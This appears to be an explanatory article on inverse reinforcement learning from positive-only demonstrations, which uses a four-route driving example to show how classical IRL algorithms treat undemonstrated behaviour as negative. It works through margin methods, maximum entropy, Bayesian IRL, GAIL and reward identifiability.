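# Inverse reinforcement learning from positive demonstrations, and the assumption that what was not demonstrated is bad

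## What demonstrations say and what they leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. It represents these goals as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores well under it. IRL instead starts with behaviour, usually a competent human's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

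Demonstration datasets usually contain only good examples. People who drive for a dataset stay on the road, and they don't mount the pavement to provide an example of a mistake. A program that has to know which behaviour is bad therefore mostly relies on an assumption that whatever the demonstrator did not do is worse than what the demonstrator did. This assumption is natural enough that it often goes unstated, but it is sometimes false because people leave good options untried.

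### Policies, trajectories and returns

IRL takes its description of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP), from reinforcement learning. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a time horizon, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. For a driver, the state might be the car's position and the traffic around it, and the actions would be steering and braking. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

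A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each action. Someone who follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted, and the expected return of a policy π is the average over the trajectories it produces:

G(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

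Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can be optimal, since two ways of doing a task may be equally good.

An inverse reinforcement learner receives states and actions but, unlike a reinforcement learner, no rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that "best explains" a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. The hard part is deciding what should count as the best explanation.

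Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Arora and Doshi report two of his reasons for it. IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. A reward function also transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms, two for the case where the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and one for the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

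Engineers also wanted a way to teach tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving. It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another, but easy to find someone who drives well. Researchers who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals took up the method for a related reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the problem of aligning a robot's values with a human's as a cooperative game. Both players receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what it is.

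### Positive, negative and unlabelled behaviour

Behaviour is positive if it has been labelled good, negative if it has been labelled bad, and unlabelled if nobody has judged it. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that somebody offers as an example of good behaviour. It has no score, so the record alone does not show whether the behaviour was the best possible or merely adequate, or how much better it was than the alternatives.

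Even the label "positive" depends on trusting the demonstrator. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the related problem of inferring which states are off limits, and explicitly assumes that every state on a demonstrated trajectory is permissible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the usual form of that trust, since robot operators differ in skill and human raters make mistakes. Its method takes as input a declared upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which still has to come from outside the trajectories.

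Behaviour outside the demonstrations is, strictly, unlabelled. Xu and Denil argued this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) for programs that learn by comparing their own attempts with an expert's and treating their own as negative examples. Early in training the negative label is about right, because the attempts are close to random and nearly all of them fail. As the program improves, the label becomes false for a growing share of attempts because more of them succeed. Xu and Denil concluded that the attempts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) likewise describes stored robot trajectories as "an unknown mixture of successes and failures".

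Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains classifiers on this kind of data, which consists of known positives and an unlabelled pool. Its central quantity is the class prior η, the share of the pool that is positive. The assumption that undemonstrated behaviour is bad is true only if η is zero, and the larger η is, the more good behaviour it mislabels. Positive examples alone do not determine η, however many there are.

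If a driver passes a collapsed bridge every day for a year and never drives onto it, the absence of that trajectory is informative. But the inference assumes that the driver knew about the bridge, could have turned onto it, and picks routes on their merits. In IRL terms, these are assumptions about the choice set (the alternatives that the driver passed over) and about how the driver chooses from it. They may well be correct for the bridge. They are wrong for a quiet side street that the driver has never heard of, even though the record shows no trips there either.

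### Four routes, one of them shown

For example, a driver might go from home to work ten times and take route A every time, although three other routes exist.

| Route | True reward | Times shown | Label in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | positive |
| B | 1 | 0 | unlabelled |
| C | 0 | 0 | unlabelled |
| D | −5 | 0 | unlabelled |

B is exactly as good as A, but the driver never takes it. C is mediocre and D is dangerous. The learner sees the trips but not the true rewards. This is an MDP with one state and one decision, after which the journey ends, so the return equals the reward of the chosen route. Always taking A, always taking B, and any mixture of the two are all optimal. If "good" means as good as A, one of the three undemonstrated routes is good and η is one third.

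IRL is also used in practice to model route choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' preferences that a team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust report that it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of IRL to a real problem.

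What can the learner conclude from ten trips along A? If it assumes that the driver behaves optimally, it can conclude that no other route is better:

r(A) ≥ r(B), r(A) ≥ r(C), r(A) ≥ r(D)

The trips imply only these three inequalities, and one trip or ten thousand would have implied the same three. The number of trips matters only if the learner also assumes something about how the driver chooses between equally good routes. Suppose the learner assumes that the driver tosses a fair coin in such cases. If A and B were equally good, ten As in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the learner would have good grounds for rating B below A. But if the routes are equally good and the driver always takes A out of habit, that conclusion would be wrong.

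If every route has the same reward, say 1, all three inequalities hold as equalities. Taking A every day is optimal because every route is optimal, including D. This constant reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about driving.

The same problem arises in MDPs of any size. In an MDP that runs forever with γ below 1, a reward of c at every step gives every policy a return of c/(1 − γ), so no policy can beat the demonstrator's. (Where episodes can end at different times, a nonzero constant favours longer or shorter ones, but a reward of zero everywhere still gives every policy the same return.) Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper calls the problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general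 readers, points out that the zero reward is a possible solution to any IRL problem, whatever the data.

The standard restrictions on the reward function do not rule out constant rewards either. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a route might be its length and its traffic. This still allows the zero reward, since all the weights can be zero. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward of a quarter for each of the four routes. They note that constraints which only require the demonstrator to be optimal, or nearly so, allow such solutions, and that a solver may return one of them depending on how it breaks ties.

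Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and Gleave and Toyer set aside differences of that kind. Other differences do change decisions, but may do so only in states that never occur in the demonstrations. The next table compares four reward functions that all satisfy the three inequalities. For each function, it shows the average true reward a planner would get by optimizing that function, first with all roads open and then with A closed for repairs. When routes tie under the function, the planner picks one of them at random.

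| Reward function | A | B | C | D | True reward, all open | True reward, A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.33 |
| Only A is good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.33 |
| B and D swapped | 1 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The third row shows the simplest form of the assumption that whatever was not demonstrated is bad. With all roads open, it performs as well as the true reward, because a planner that stays on the demonstrated route never exposes the assumption's errors about the others. This partly explains the assumption's popularity. When A is closed, the planner has no grounds for preferring B to D, and it drives the dangerous route one time in three. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in carrying an expert's behaviour over to a new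 environment, since rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies there. The difficulty is a particular problem for IRL because transfer to new circumstances was one of Russell's reasons for learning a reward.

Requiring A to be strictly better than every other route rules out the constant reward and the swapped one, but it also rules out the true reward, because B is as good as A. Any learner with this requirement must score B too low. B then becomes a false negative, a good option that counts as bad only because nobody demonstrated it.

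So a learner that has only positive examples must either add an assumption about B, C and D or remain ignorant of which of them are bad. Working algorithms add an assumption. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as far as possible from suboptimal ones, and Rawat and Rust describe later algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward from the many that fit. The assumption can be much milder than "everything else is bad", such as "about a third of the other routes are fine". Another option is to collect different data. A preference pair, such as a judgement that C is better than D, gives direct information about routes that nobody drove. Gleave and Toyer hold that asking people for such comparisons can avoid the ambiguity, but requires more mental effort from the person who answers. Comparisons may avoid it only for the routes that somebody thinks to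 ask about, rather than in general.

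## How the classical algorithms supply the missing negatives

Classical IRL algorithms fit a reward function by comparing the demonstrations with the other actions open to the demonstrator, a few policies that the program generated, or every trajectory that the environment allows. They lower the score of whatever they compare the demonstrations with, so behaviour that nobody judged becomes a negative example. In the four-route example, we can work out by hand what each algorithm does to B, the good route that the driver never takes, and to D, the dangerous one.

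### Optimality constraints and the margin heuristic

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards make the observed policy optimal. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated action, Pₐ the matrix under some other action a, R the list of rewards for each state, and V the list of values, meaning the expected return from each state under the observed policy. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from Bellman's equation, which relates the value of a state to its immediate reward and to the values of the states that follow. The immediate reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action and cancels. What remains is a requirement that the demonstrated action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

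P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

The values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

For the four routes, the condition reduces to the three inequalities of the previous section. These permit ties, so they don't require B to be below A.

To choose among the reward functions that make the observed policy optimal, Ng and Russell favoured those that separate it from "other, sub-optimal policies". The demonstrations do not show which other policies are suboptimal, so in practice their algorithm separates the observed policy from all of them. As The Gradient explains, it maximises the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one. (Course slides from Brown University (2024) add up the gaps to all the other actions instead.)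 Doubling every reward doubles the gap, so Ng and Russell capped the size of the rewards to stop the gap from growing without limit. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

Suppose that each route has its own reward between −1 and 1, and that the program maximises

r(A) − max{r(B), r(C), r(D)} − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)| + |r(C)| + |r(D)|)

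Raising r(A) from 0 to 1 widens the gap by 1 and adds λ to the penalty. Lowering the other three rewards from 0 to −1 also widens the gap by 1 but adds 3λ to the penalty, because three rewards change. If λ is below one third, the solution is therefore 1 for A and −1 for everything else. If λ is between one third and 1, the solution is 1 for A and 0 for everything else, which is the "only A is good" reward from the earlier table. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs any gap, and all four rewards are 0. No value of λ gives B a higher reward than D.

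The Gradient describes Ng and Russell's algorithm for finite sets of trajectories as a loop. The program starts with a random policy and searches for the reward weights under which the expert outscores that policy by the most. It then trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds it to the set of policies the expert is compared against, and repeats. The negative examples in this version are whatever policies the program has generated.

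### Apprenticeship learning and maximum-margin planning

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but changed its purpose. In their weighted-sum reward, w·φ(s), w holds the weights and φ(s) the features of state s. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average, so its expected return is w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights w of length at most 1,

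|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

The learner's policy then earns almost as much as the expert's under the true reward, whatever that reward is, so the learner doesn't need to identify it.

To get there, the algorithm searches in each round for the weights that maximise the expert's lead t over every policy found so far:

w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for each earlier policy πⱼ

Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine solves this same problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Here the expert's point has the label 1 and the learner's earlier policies have the label −1. The blog post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also describes the step as training a classifier to tell the expert from every strategy tried so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier mistakes for the expert's.

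The −1 labels can be badly wrong. Suppose each route has its own feature and the randomly chosen starting policy always takes B. The weights that best separate A from B are 0.71 for A, −0.71 for B, and 0 for C and D. The best policy under these weights takes A, as the expert does, so the algorithm stops. B now has the lowest score, lower even than D, only because the starting policy happened to take it. If someone reused this reward while A was closed, a planner would choose between C and D and get −2.5 on average, which is worse than the −1.33 it would get by picking an open route at random. If the starting policy had instead chosen among the four routes at random, B, C and D would have received equal negative weights.

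This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which covers the policy but not the reward. They state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Their goal was to drive as well as the expert in the same environment, so a wrong score for B matters only if someone wants to use the reward elsewhere.

Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, makes a stronger demand. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a method built on a loss function that measures how far a learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator. The demonstration has to beat every alternative by a margin equal to that alternative's loss:

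r(demonstration) ≥ r(alternative) + loss(alternative)

With a loss of 1 for every route except A, the smallest rewards that satisfy the constraint (by the sum of their squares) are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others. The true reward violates the constraint, because B is no worse than A under it and the constraint requires B to be worse by at least 1. By contrast, the true reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, but their heuristic then selects a different one.

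Ziebart and colleagues objected to the method for a different reason. It runs into trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which they say happens quite often, for instance when the demonstrator is imperfect. If the driver had taken A nine times and B once, the constraints would require A to beat B by 1 and B to beat A by 1. Implementations handle such conflicts by penalising violations instead of forbidding them. A designer can also choose a gentler loss, such as the length of road that an alternative does not share with the demonstration, so that a near-copy of A needs to be only slightly worse. That would be reasonable, but it relies on the designer's knowledge, since the demonstrator has given no information about near-copies.

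### The partition function in maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations, and the principle of maximum entropy picks the most spread-out of them, the one that adds no preference beyond what the features require. In a deterministic environment, it gives each trajectory ζ the probability

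P(ζ) = exp(r(ζ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(ζ′)) over all trajectories ζ′

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better options are more likely but not certain. The partition function Z sums these exponentials over every trajectory the environment allows, whether or not anyone demonstrated it.

The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

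L = (average reward of the demonstrations) − log Z

Raising the reward of an undemonstrated trajectory leaves the first term alone and increases Z, so it always lowers L. This is where the missing negatives enter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(ζ), differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇L = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

where f̃ stands for the average features of the demonstrations. The gradient equals the demonstrated features minus the features expected under the model. Each step of learning raises the weight of features that the demonstrator shows more often than the model predicts and lowers the weight of features that the model overpredicts. With one free reward per trajectory, an undemonstrated trajectory loses score at a rate equal to the probability that the model currently gives it. Nobody has to call it bad. The probabilities add up to one, so anything that gains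 probability takes it from something else.

Gleave and Toyer instead derive the reward by looking for the highest-entropy policy that matches the demonstrator's average features. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on this matching constraint. Without the constraint, the highest-entropy policy acts at random. Negative weights steer it away from features it would otherwise visit more often than the demonstrator did. Gleave and Toyer use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's actions. Ordinary entropy over whole trajectories also counts randomness in the environment, so in stochastic settings it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

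For the four routes, start with one free reward per route and set all of them to zero. The model gives each route a probability of 0.25, while the data consist entirely of A, so the gradient is

0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of B, C and D

A's reward goes up and the rewards of the other three routes go down together. At every later step, the gradient for A is 1 − P(A), which is positive as long as the model gives the other routes any probability. A's reward therefore grows without bound, and there is no best reward because widening the gap always gives a better one.

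A penalty on large rewards stops the growth. If the learner subtracts 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards from L, the optimal rewards are 1.91 for A and −0.64 for each of the others, and the model gives A a probability of 0.81. If the penalty is ten times smaller, the rewards are 3.35 and −1.12. The size of the gap therefore depends on the penalty, but B, C and D remain tied under any penalty that treats the routes alike. B is a false negative, and the learner cannot identify D as dangerous, because the data do not distinguish among the three routes.

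### Shared features

Practical systems rarely give every trajectory its own reward. They score trajectories by their features, so behaviour that nobody demonstrated can score higher because it shares features with demonstrated behaviour. Suppose that A and B follow main roads, C and D do not, and the learner has a single weight, for main roads. Every demonstration follows main roads, so the weight rises, and B's score rises with A's even though only A was demonstrated.

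Suppose the designer had picked a different feature, such as a high speed limit, which A shares with D. The table compares the three designs after the same ten trips and with the same penalty. The last two columns give the average true reward of a planner that optimises the learned scores and breaks ties at random.

| Features | A | B | C | D | True reward, all open | True reward, A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
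| One per route | 1.91 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 | 1 | −1.33 |
| One shared by A and B | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared by A and D | 1.63 | 0 | 0 | 1.63 | −2 | −5 |

In the second row, B has recovered completely, and a planner that finds A closed does as well as possible. In the third row, D has recovered by the same mechanism. The demonstrations don't favour either design, because both give ten trips along A exactly the same probability. The different results come from the choice of features, which was right in one case because the designer knew something about roads.

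A designer who compared feature sets by how well they explained the trips would discard the set that gets B right. That set gives routes A and B the same score, so the model can never give A a probability above one half, and ten As in a row have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance. A set with separate rewards for the two routes can bring that chance as close to 1 as the penalty allows.

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for a study of taxi routes. They recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for twelve weeks and modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments. A path's reward depended on just 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns, so a street that no taxi used could still get a sensible score based on similar streets. On withheld trips, the model's most likely path shared 78.79 per cent of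 its distance with the driver's actual path, compared with 75.29 per cent for maximum-margin planning and 72.38 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This is good evidence that maximum entropy predicts which way taxis go, but it barely tests the scores for routes that taxis never take, because the withheld trips were also demonstrations.

To save computation and limit cycles, the study computed the partition function over "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths" instead of every possible path. Training never directly lowers the reward of an option outside that class. If a learner with one reward per route left D out of the sum, D would keep its starting reward of zero while B and C went negative, and a planner would choose D if A were closed. Shared features protected the taxi model from this, at least where bad roads share features with roads inside the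 class. The list of alternatives is still a design decision, and a shorter list doesn't necessarily make the learner more cautious.

### What ten identical trips imply about the driver

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the driver is Boltzmann-rational. The true rewards are known in this example, so it is possible to check whether a Boltzmann-rational driver would have produced the data:

P(A) = e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻⁵) = 2.718 / 6.443 = 0.422

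Such a driver would take B as often as A and would take C on about one trip in six. The probability of ten As in a row is 0.422¹⁰, or about 0.0002. Even if the driver were less likely to take inferior routes, ten As in a row would still be no more likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin, because A and B are equally good.

Other explanations make ten As in a row much more likely. If the driver has never heard of B, the choice is among A, C and D, and the probability of A rises to 0.730. The probability of ten in a row is then about 0.043, some 240 times higher than if the driver chose from the full set of routes each time. If the driver chose once and has followed habit ever since, ten As are as likely as one, at 0.422. The learner in the previous examples had to assume ten separate choices from the full set, which ruled out both explanations, so it could explain the trips only by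 making A far better than B.

The same formula has another interpretation in the economics of choice. Rawat and Rust show that the probabilities in modern IRL match those of the multinomial logit, a standard econometric model in which people always choose the best option but their preferences include random shocks that the observer does not see. On this reading, the driver makes no mistakes, and takes an apparently worse route on days when something unrecorded makes it the better choice. The calculation above still assumes that the shocks are independent from day to day. A lasting preference, perhaps for the view along A, would also produce ten identical trips. In that case the learner would be right to rate A above B for this driver, but not for other users.

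### The likelihood in Bayesian IRL

The methods so far end with a single reward function. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × P(demonstrations | r)

Ziebart and colleagues describe the likelihood as a Boltzmann model of single actions. In state s, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Each exponential is divided by the sum over all actions available in s, so the undemonstrated actions again appear in the denominator. A reward function that rates them highly makes the demonstrated action less probable and loses posterior probability.

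Normalising over actions can give equally good paths different probabilities, which Ziebart and colleagues illustrate with three such paths between two points. Two of them share their first stretch of road, and the third is separate from the start. The two actions at the first junction are equally good, so each gets a probability of a half. The separate path therefore gets 50 per cent, and the other two get 25 per cent each. Maximum entropy over whole paths gives each of the three a third. How much a method lowers the probability of an undemonstrated path may therefore depend on where the junctions are, even when the rewards are equal.

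Bayesian IRL can represent uncertainty about the reward because, as Gleave and Toyer note, it gives some probability to every reward function compatible with the demonstrations, provided the prior does. They add that it is difficult to scale and that by 2022 researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. The uncertainty may also disappear quickly. Suppose the learner knows that A's reward is 1 and considers the values 1, 0 and −5 equally likely for each of the other routes, independently. The table shows its beliefs about B as the trips accumulate. Its beliefs about C and D change in the same way.

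| | B is as good as A (1) | B is mediocre (0) | B is dangerous (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one trip along A | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| After ten trips along A | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

One trip shifts the learner's beliefs modestly, which seems about right for one observation. After ten, the learner is 95 per cent sure that an excellent road is dangerous, because a driver is most likely to avoid the alternatives every time if they are terrible. If the ten trips came from one decision and a habit, the second row would be the correct one, and more trips of the same kind would make the error worse. So a posterior distribution protects against overconfidence only where the model of the driver is roughly right.

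### The discriminator in adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) returns to the idea of a classifier, with a neural network in place of Abbeel and Ng's support vector machine. The network, called the discriminator, receives samples of the expert's behaviour with the label 1 and samples of the agent's own behaviour with the label 0. (Some versions swap the two numbers.) For each sample x, it outputs q(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the expert, and training maximises

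E[log q(x)] over the expert's samples + E[log(1 − q(x))] over the agent's samples

The second term lowers q for behaviour outside the demonstrations. Meanwhile, the agent learns by reinforcement, with a reward that increases with q, such as −log(1 − q).

With unlimited data, one can work out the best discriminator separately for each x. Let p(x) be the frequency of x in the expert's behaviour and g(x) its frequency in the agent's. Setting the derivative of p log q + g log(1 − q) to zero gives

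q(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

An agent that begins by choosing among the four routes at random takes A a quarter of the time, so q(A) = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. For B, C and D, p is zero and so is q. The agent's reward is 1.61 for A and 0 for the others. B gets the same score as D even though the agent has driven both.

Training then moves the agent towards A. When it takes A every time, p(A) and g(A) are both 1 and q(A) is one half. The agent no longer produces samples of B, C or D, and the formula gives zero divided by zero for them, so the network's scores for those routes are left over from earlier training or come from their resemblance to A. The agent's trips along A are still labelled 0 although they match the demonstrations perfectly, which is the most extreme case of the error that Xu and Denil described. With ideal data the error is harmless, because the discriminator's best possible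 output is one half, but with few demonstrations a flexible network can learn to separate the agent's trips from the demonstrations by irrelevant details.

GAIL and maximum entropy penalise different alternatives. Maximum entropy's partition function covers everything in the choice set, including routes the agent never tries. GAIL's discriminator, like the margin step in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, penalises only what the agent has tried, so an agent that never explores D gets no direct information about it, true or false.

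### Demonstrations as choices from an unseen set

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe what these methods have in common. IRL data contain no explicit comparisons, but one can derive them by assuming that the demonstrator prefers the demonstrated trajectory to all others. Each demonstration then implies a set of preference pairs. For the driver there are three: A over B, A over C and A over D. For a task with twenty successive yes-or-no decisions, a single demonstration implies 1,048,575 pairs, none of which anyone has examined. Wirth and colleagues conclude that many algorithms for explicit preferences can run on demonstrations and that many IRL algorithms can run on preferences.

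Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the alternatives into the formula explicitly. They treat any piece of human feedback as a choice c\* from a set of options C, made by a Boltzmann-rational person:

P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β r(c\*)) / Σ exp(β r(c)) over all c in C

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy description of someone who settles for an option within some distance of the best. The larger that distance, the smaller β. Different kinds of feedback differ mainly in C. When someone compares two trajectories, C contains those two, and the learner knows this. When someone switches a robot off, C contains switching it off and letting it continue. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown, and neither the person nor the learner ever lists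 them.

The set of alternatives matters as much as the choice. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A person who compares two paths that both reach the goal conveys nothing about whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of a path to the goal does convey this, but only because the assumed alternatives include paths that stop short. Much of the extra information that a demonstration gives over a single comparison therefore comes from alternatives that the learner assumes the demonstrator had. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward, because an implicit choice set "is not explicitly observed".

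For example, the driver who has never heard of B is choosing from {A, C, D}, so those choices carry no information about B. A learner that assumes the choice set is {A, B, C, D} counts the ten trips as ten rejections of B. Correcting the assumed choice set would remove the error without any new trips, but it would require knowing which options the driver knew about.

Even with the correct choice set, an optimal demonstration shows only that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as the alternatives, which is weaker than showing that it is preferred. Jeon and colleagues show that when β becomes very large, the formula turns into a set of constraints, r(demonstration) ≥ r(alternative), which allow ties. The definition of regret in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why ties must be allowed. Regret is the amount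 by which behaviour falls short of optimal decision-making, so it is zero for optimal behaviour and positive for any other behaviour. If route A is optimal, its regret is zero, but another route may also be optimal and have zero regret.

The regrets of the four routes are 0 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 6 for D. In the model of human preferences that Knox and colleagues propose, the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference in regret. Under this model, a person comparing A with each alternative would choose A with probability 0.5 against B, 0.73 against C and 0.998 against D. The set of pairs that Wirth and colleagues describe records A as preferred in all three comparisons, even though A and B have equal regret, and does not show that the preference for A is weaker against C than against D.

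Wirth and colleagues define strict preference, weak preference and indifference, but report that a common simplification in preference learning is to assume that all preferences are strict. Under that assumption, one of any two trajectories must be better than the other.

The classical methods differ in how strongly they assume that B is worse than A, and this affects how they treat the true reward. Maximum-margin planning, applied strictly, rules out the true reward after a single trip, because A does not beat B by the required margin. Maximum entropy does not exclude it but ranks it low. After one trip, the true reward gives the data a probability of 0.42, and after ten trips 0.0002, while other rewards can come close to 1 in both cases. In the Bayesian example, the true reward is one of 27 candidates, so it begins with a probability of 3.7 per cent. One trip reduces that only to 3.3 per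 cent, but ten reduce it to 0.02 per cent. Of these three methods, the Bayesian one is therefore the mildest when data are scarce, but it loses most of that advantage when the driver makes many trips. Ng and Russell's constraints without the margin heuristic are milder still. However many trips the driver makes, they never count against the true reward, though the same is true of the constant reward.

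## What theory says demonstrations can identify

Each classical algorithm outputs one reward function or a probability distribution over several. Identifiability theorems describe the set of all reward functions that would still fit with unlimited demonstrations. If every function in that set ranks route B below route A, the demonstrations support that ranking, at least under the assumed model of the driver. Otherwise, a learner that ranks B below A got the ranking from something other than the demonstrations.

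### Equivalence classes of reward functions

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function f. Its input is the true reward function, and its output is what the learner would observe with unlimited data, for example the demonstrator's exact policy. Two reward functions are equivalent for that source if they give the same output:

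f(R₁) = f(R₂)

No amount of data from the source can distinguish between equivalent reward functions. A learner can at best find the true reward's equivalence class, which is the set of all reward functions equivalent to it. A source identifies the reward "up to" certain changes when those changes are exactly the ones that keep a reward function in its class. For example, if a source identifies the reward up to an additive constant, the learner can work out the difference between any two reward values but not their overall level.

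Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward, such as the set of optimal policies. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), any reward in the class gives the right answer. Whether the demonstrations are sufficient therefore depends on what the reward will be used for.

### Scaling and potential shaping

Doubling every reward changes no decision. Potential shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but this is less obvious. The example of the four routes can't illustrate it, because choosing a route doesn't lead to further decisions.

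Suppose a driver is either at home or at work, and in each period either stays put or drives to the other place. The reward is 1 for staying at work, 0 for staying at home, and −0.5 for driving in either direction. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the best plan is to drive to work and stay there.

To shape this reward, pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

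where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) gained at one step cancels the −Φ(s′) charged at the next, once discounting is taken into account. Only −Φ of the starting state survives. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and no choice between them changes.

With a potential of 0 for home and 2 for work, the rewards become those in the third column. The last two columns give Q, the return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards.

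| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q, true | Q, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Home, drive to work | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Work, drive home | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

Under the true reward, the driver earns a wage for each period at work. Under the shaped reward, the driver earns nothing for being at work, but gains 0.5 for driving there and loses 2.5 for leaving. Yet under both rewards, driving to work beats staying at home by 0.25, and staying at work beats leaving by 2.25.

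### What an optimal driver reveals

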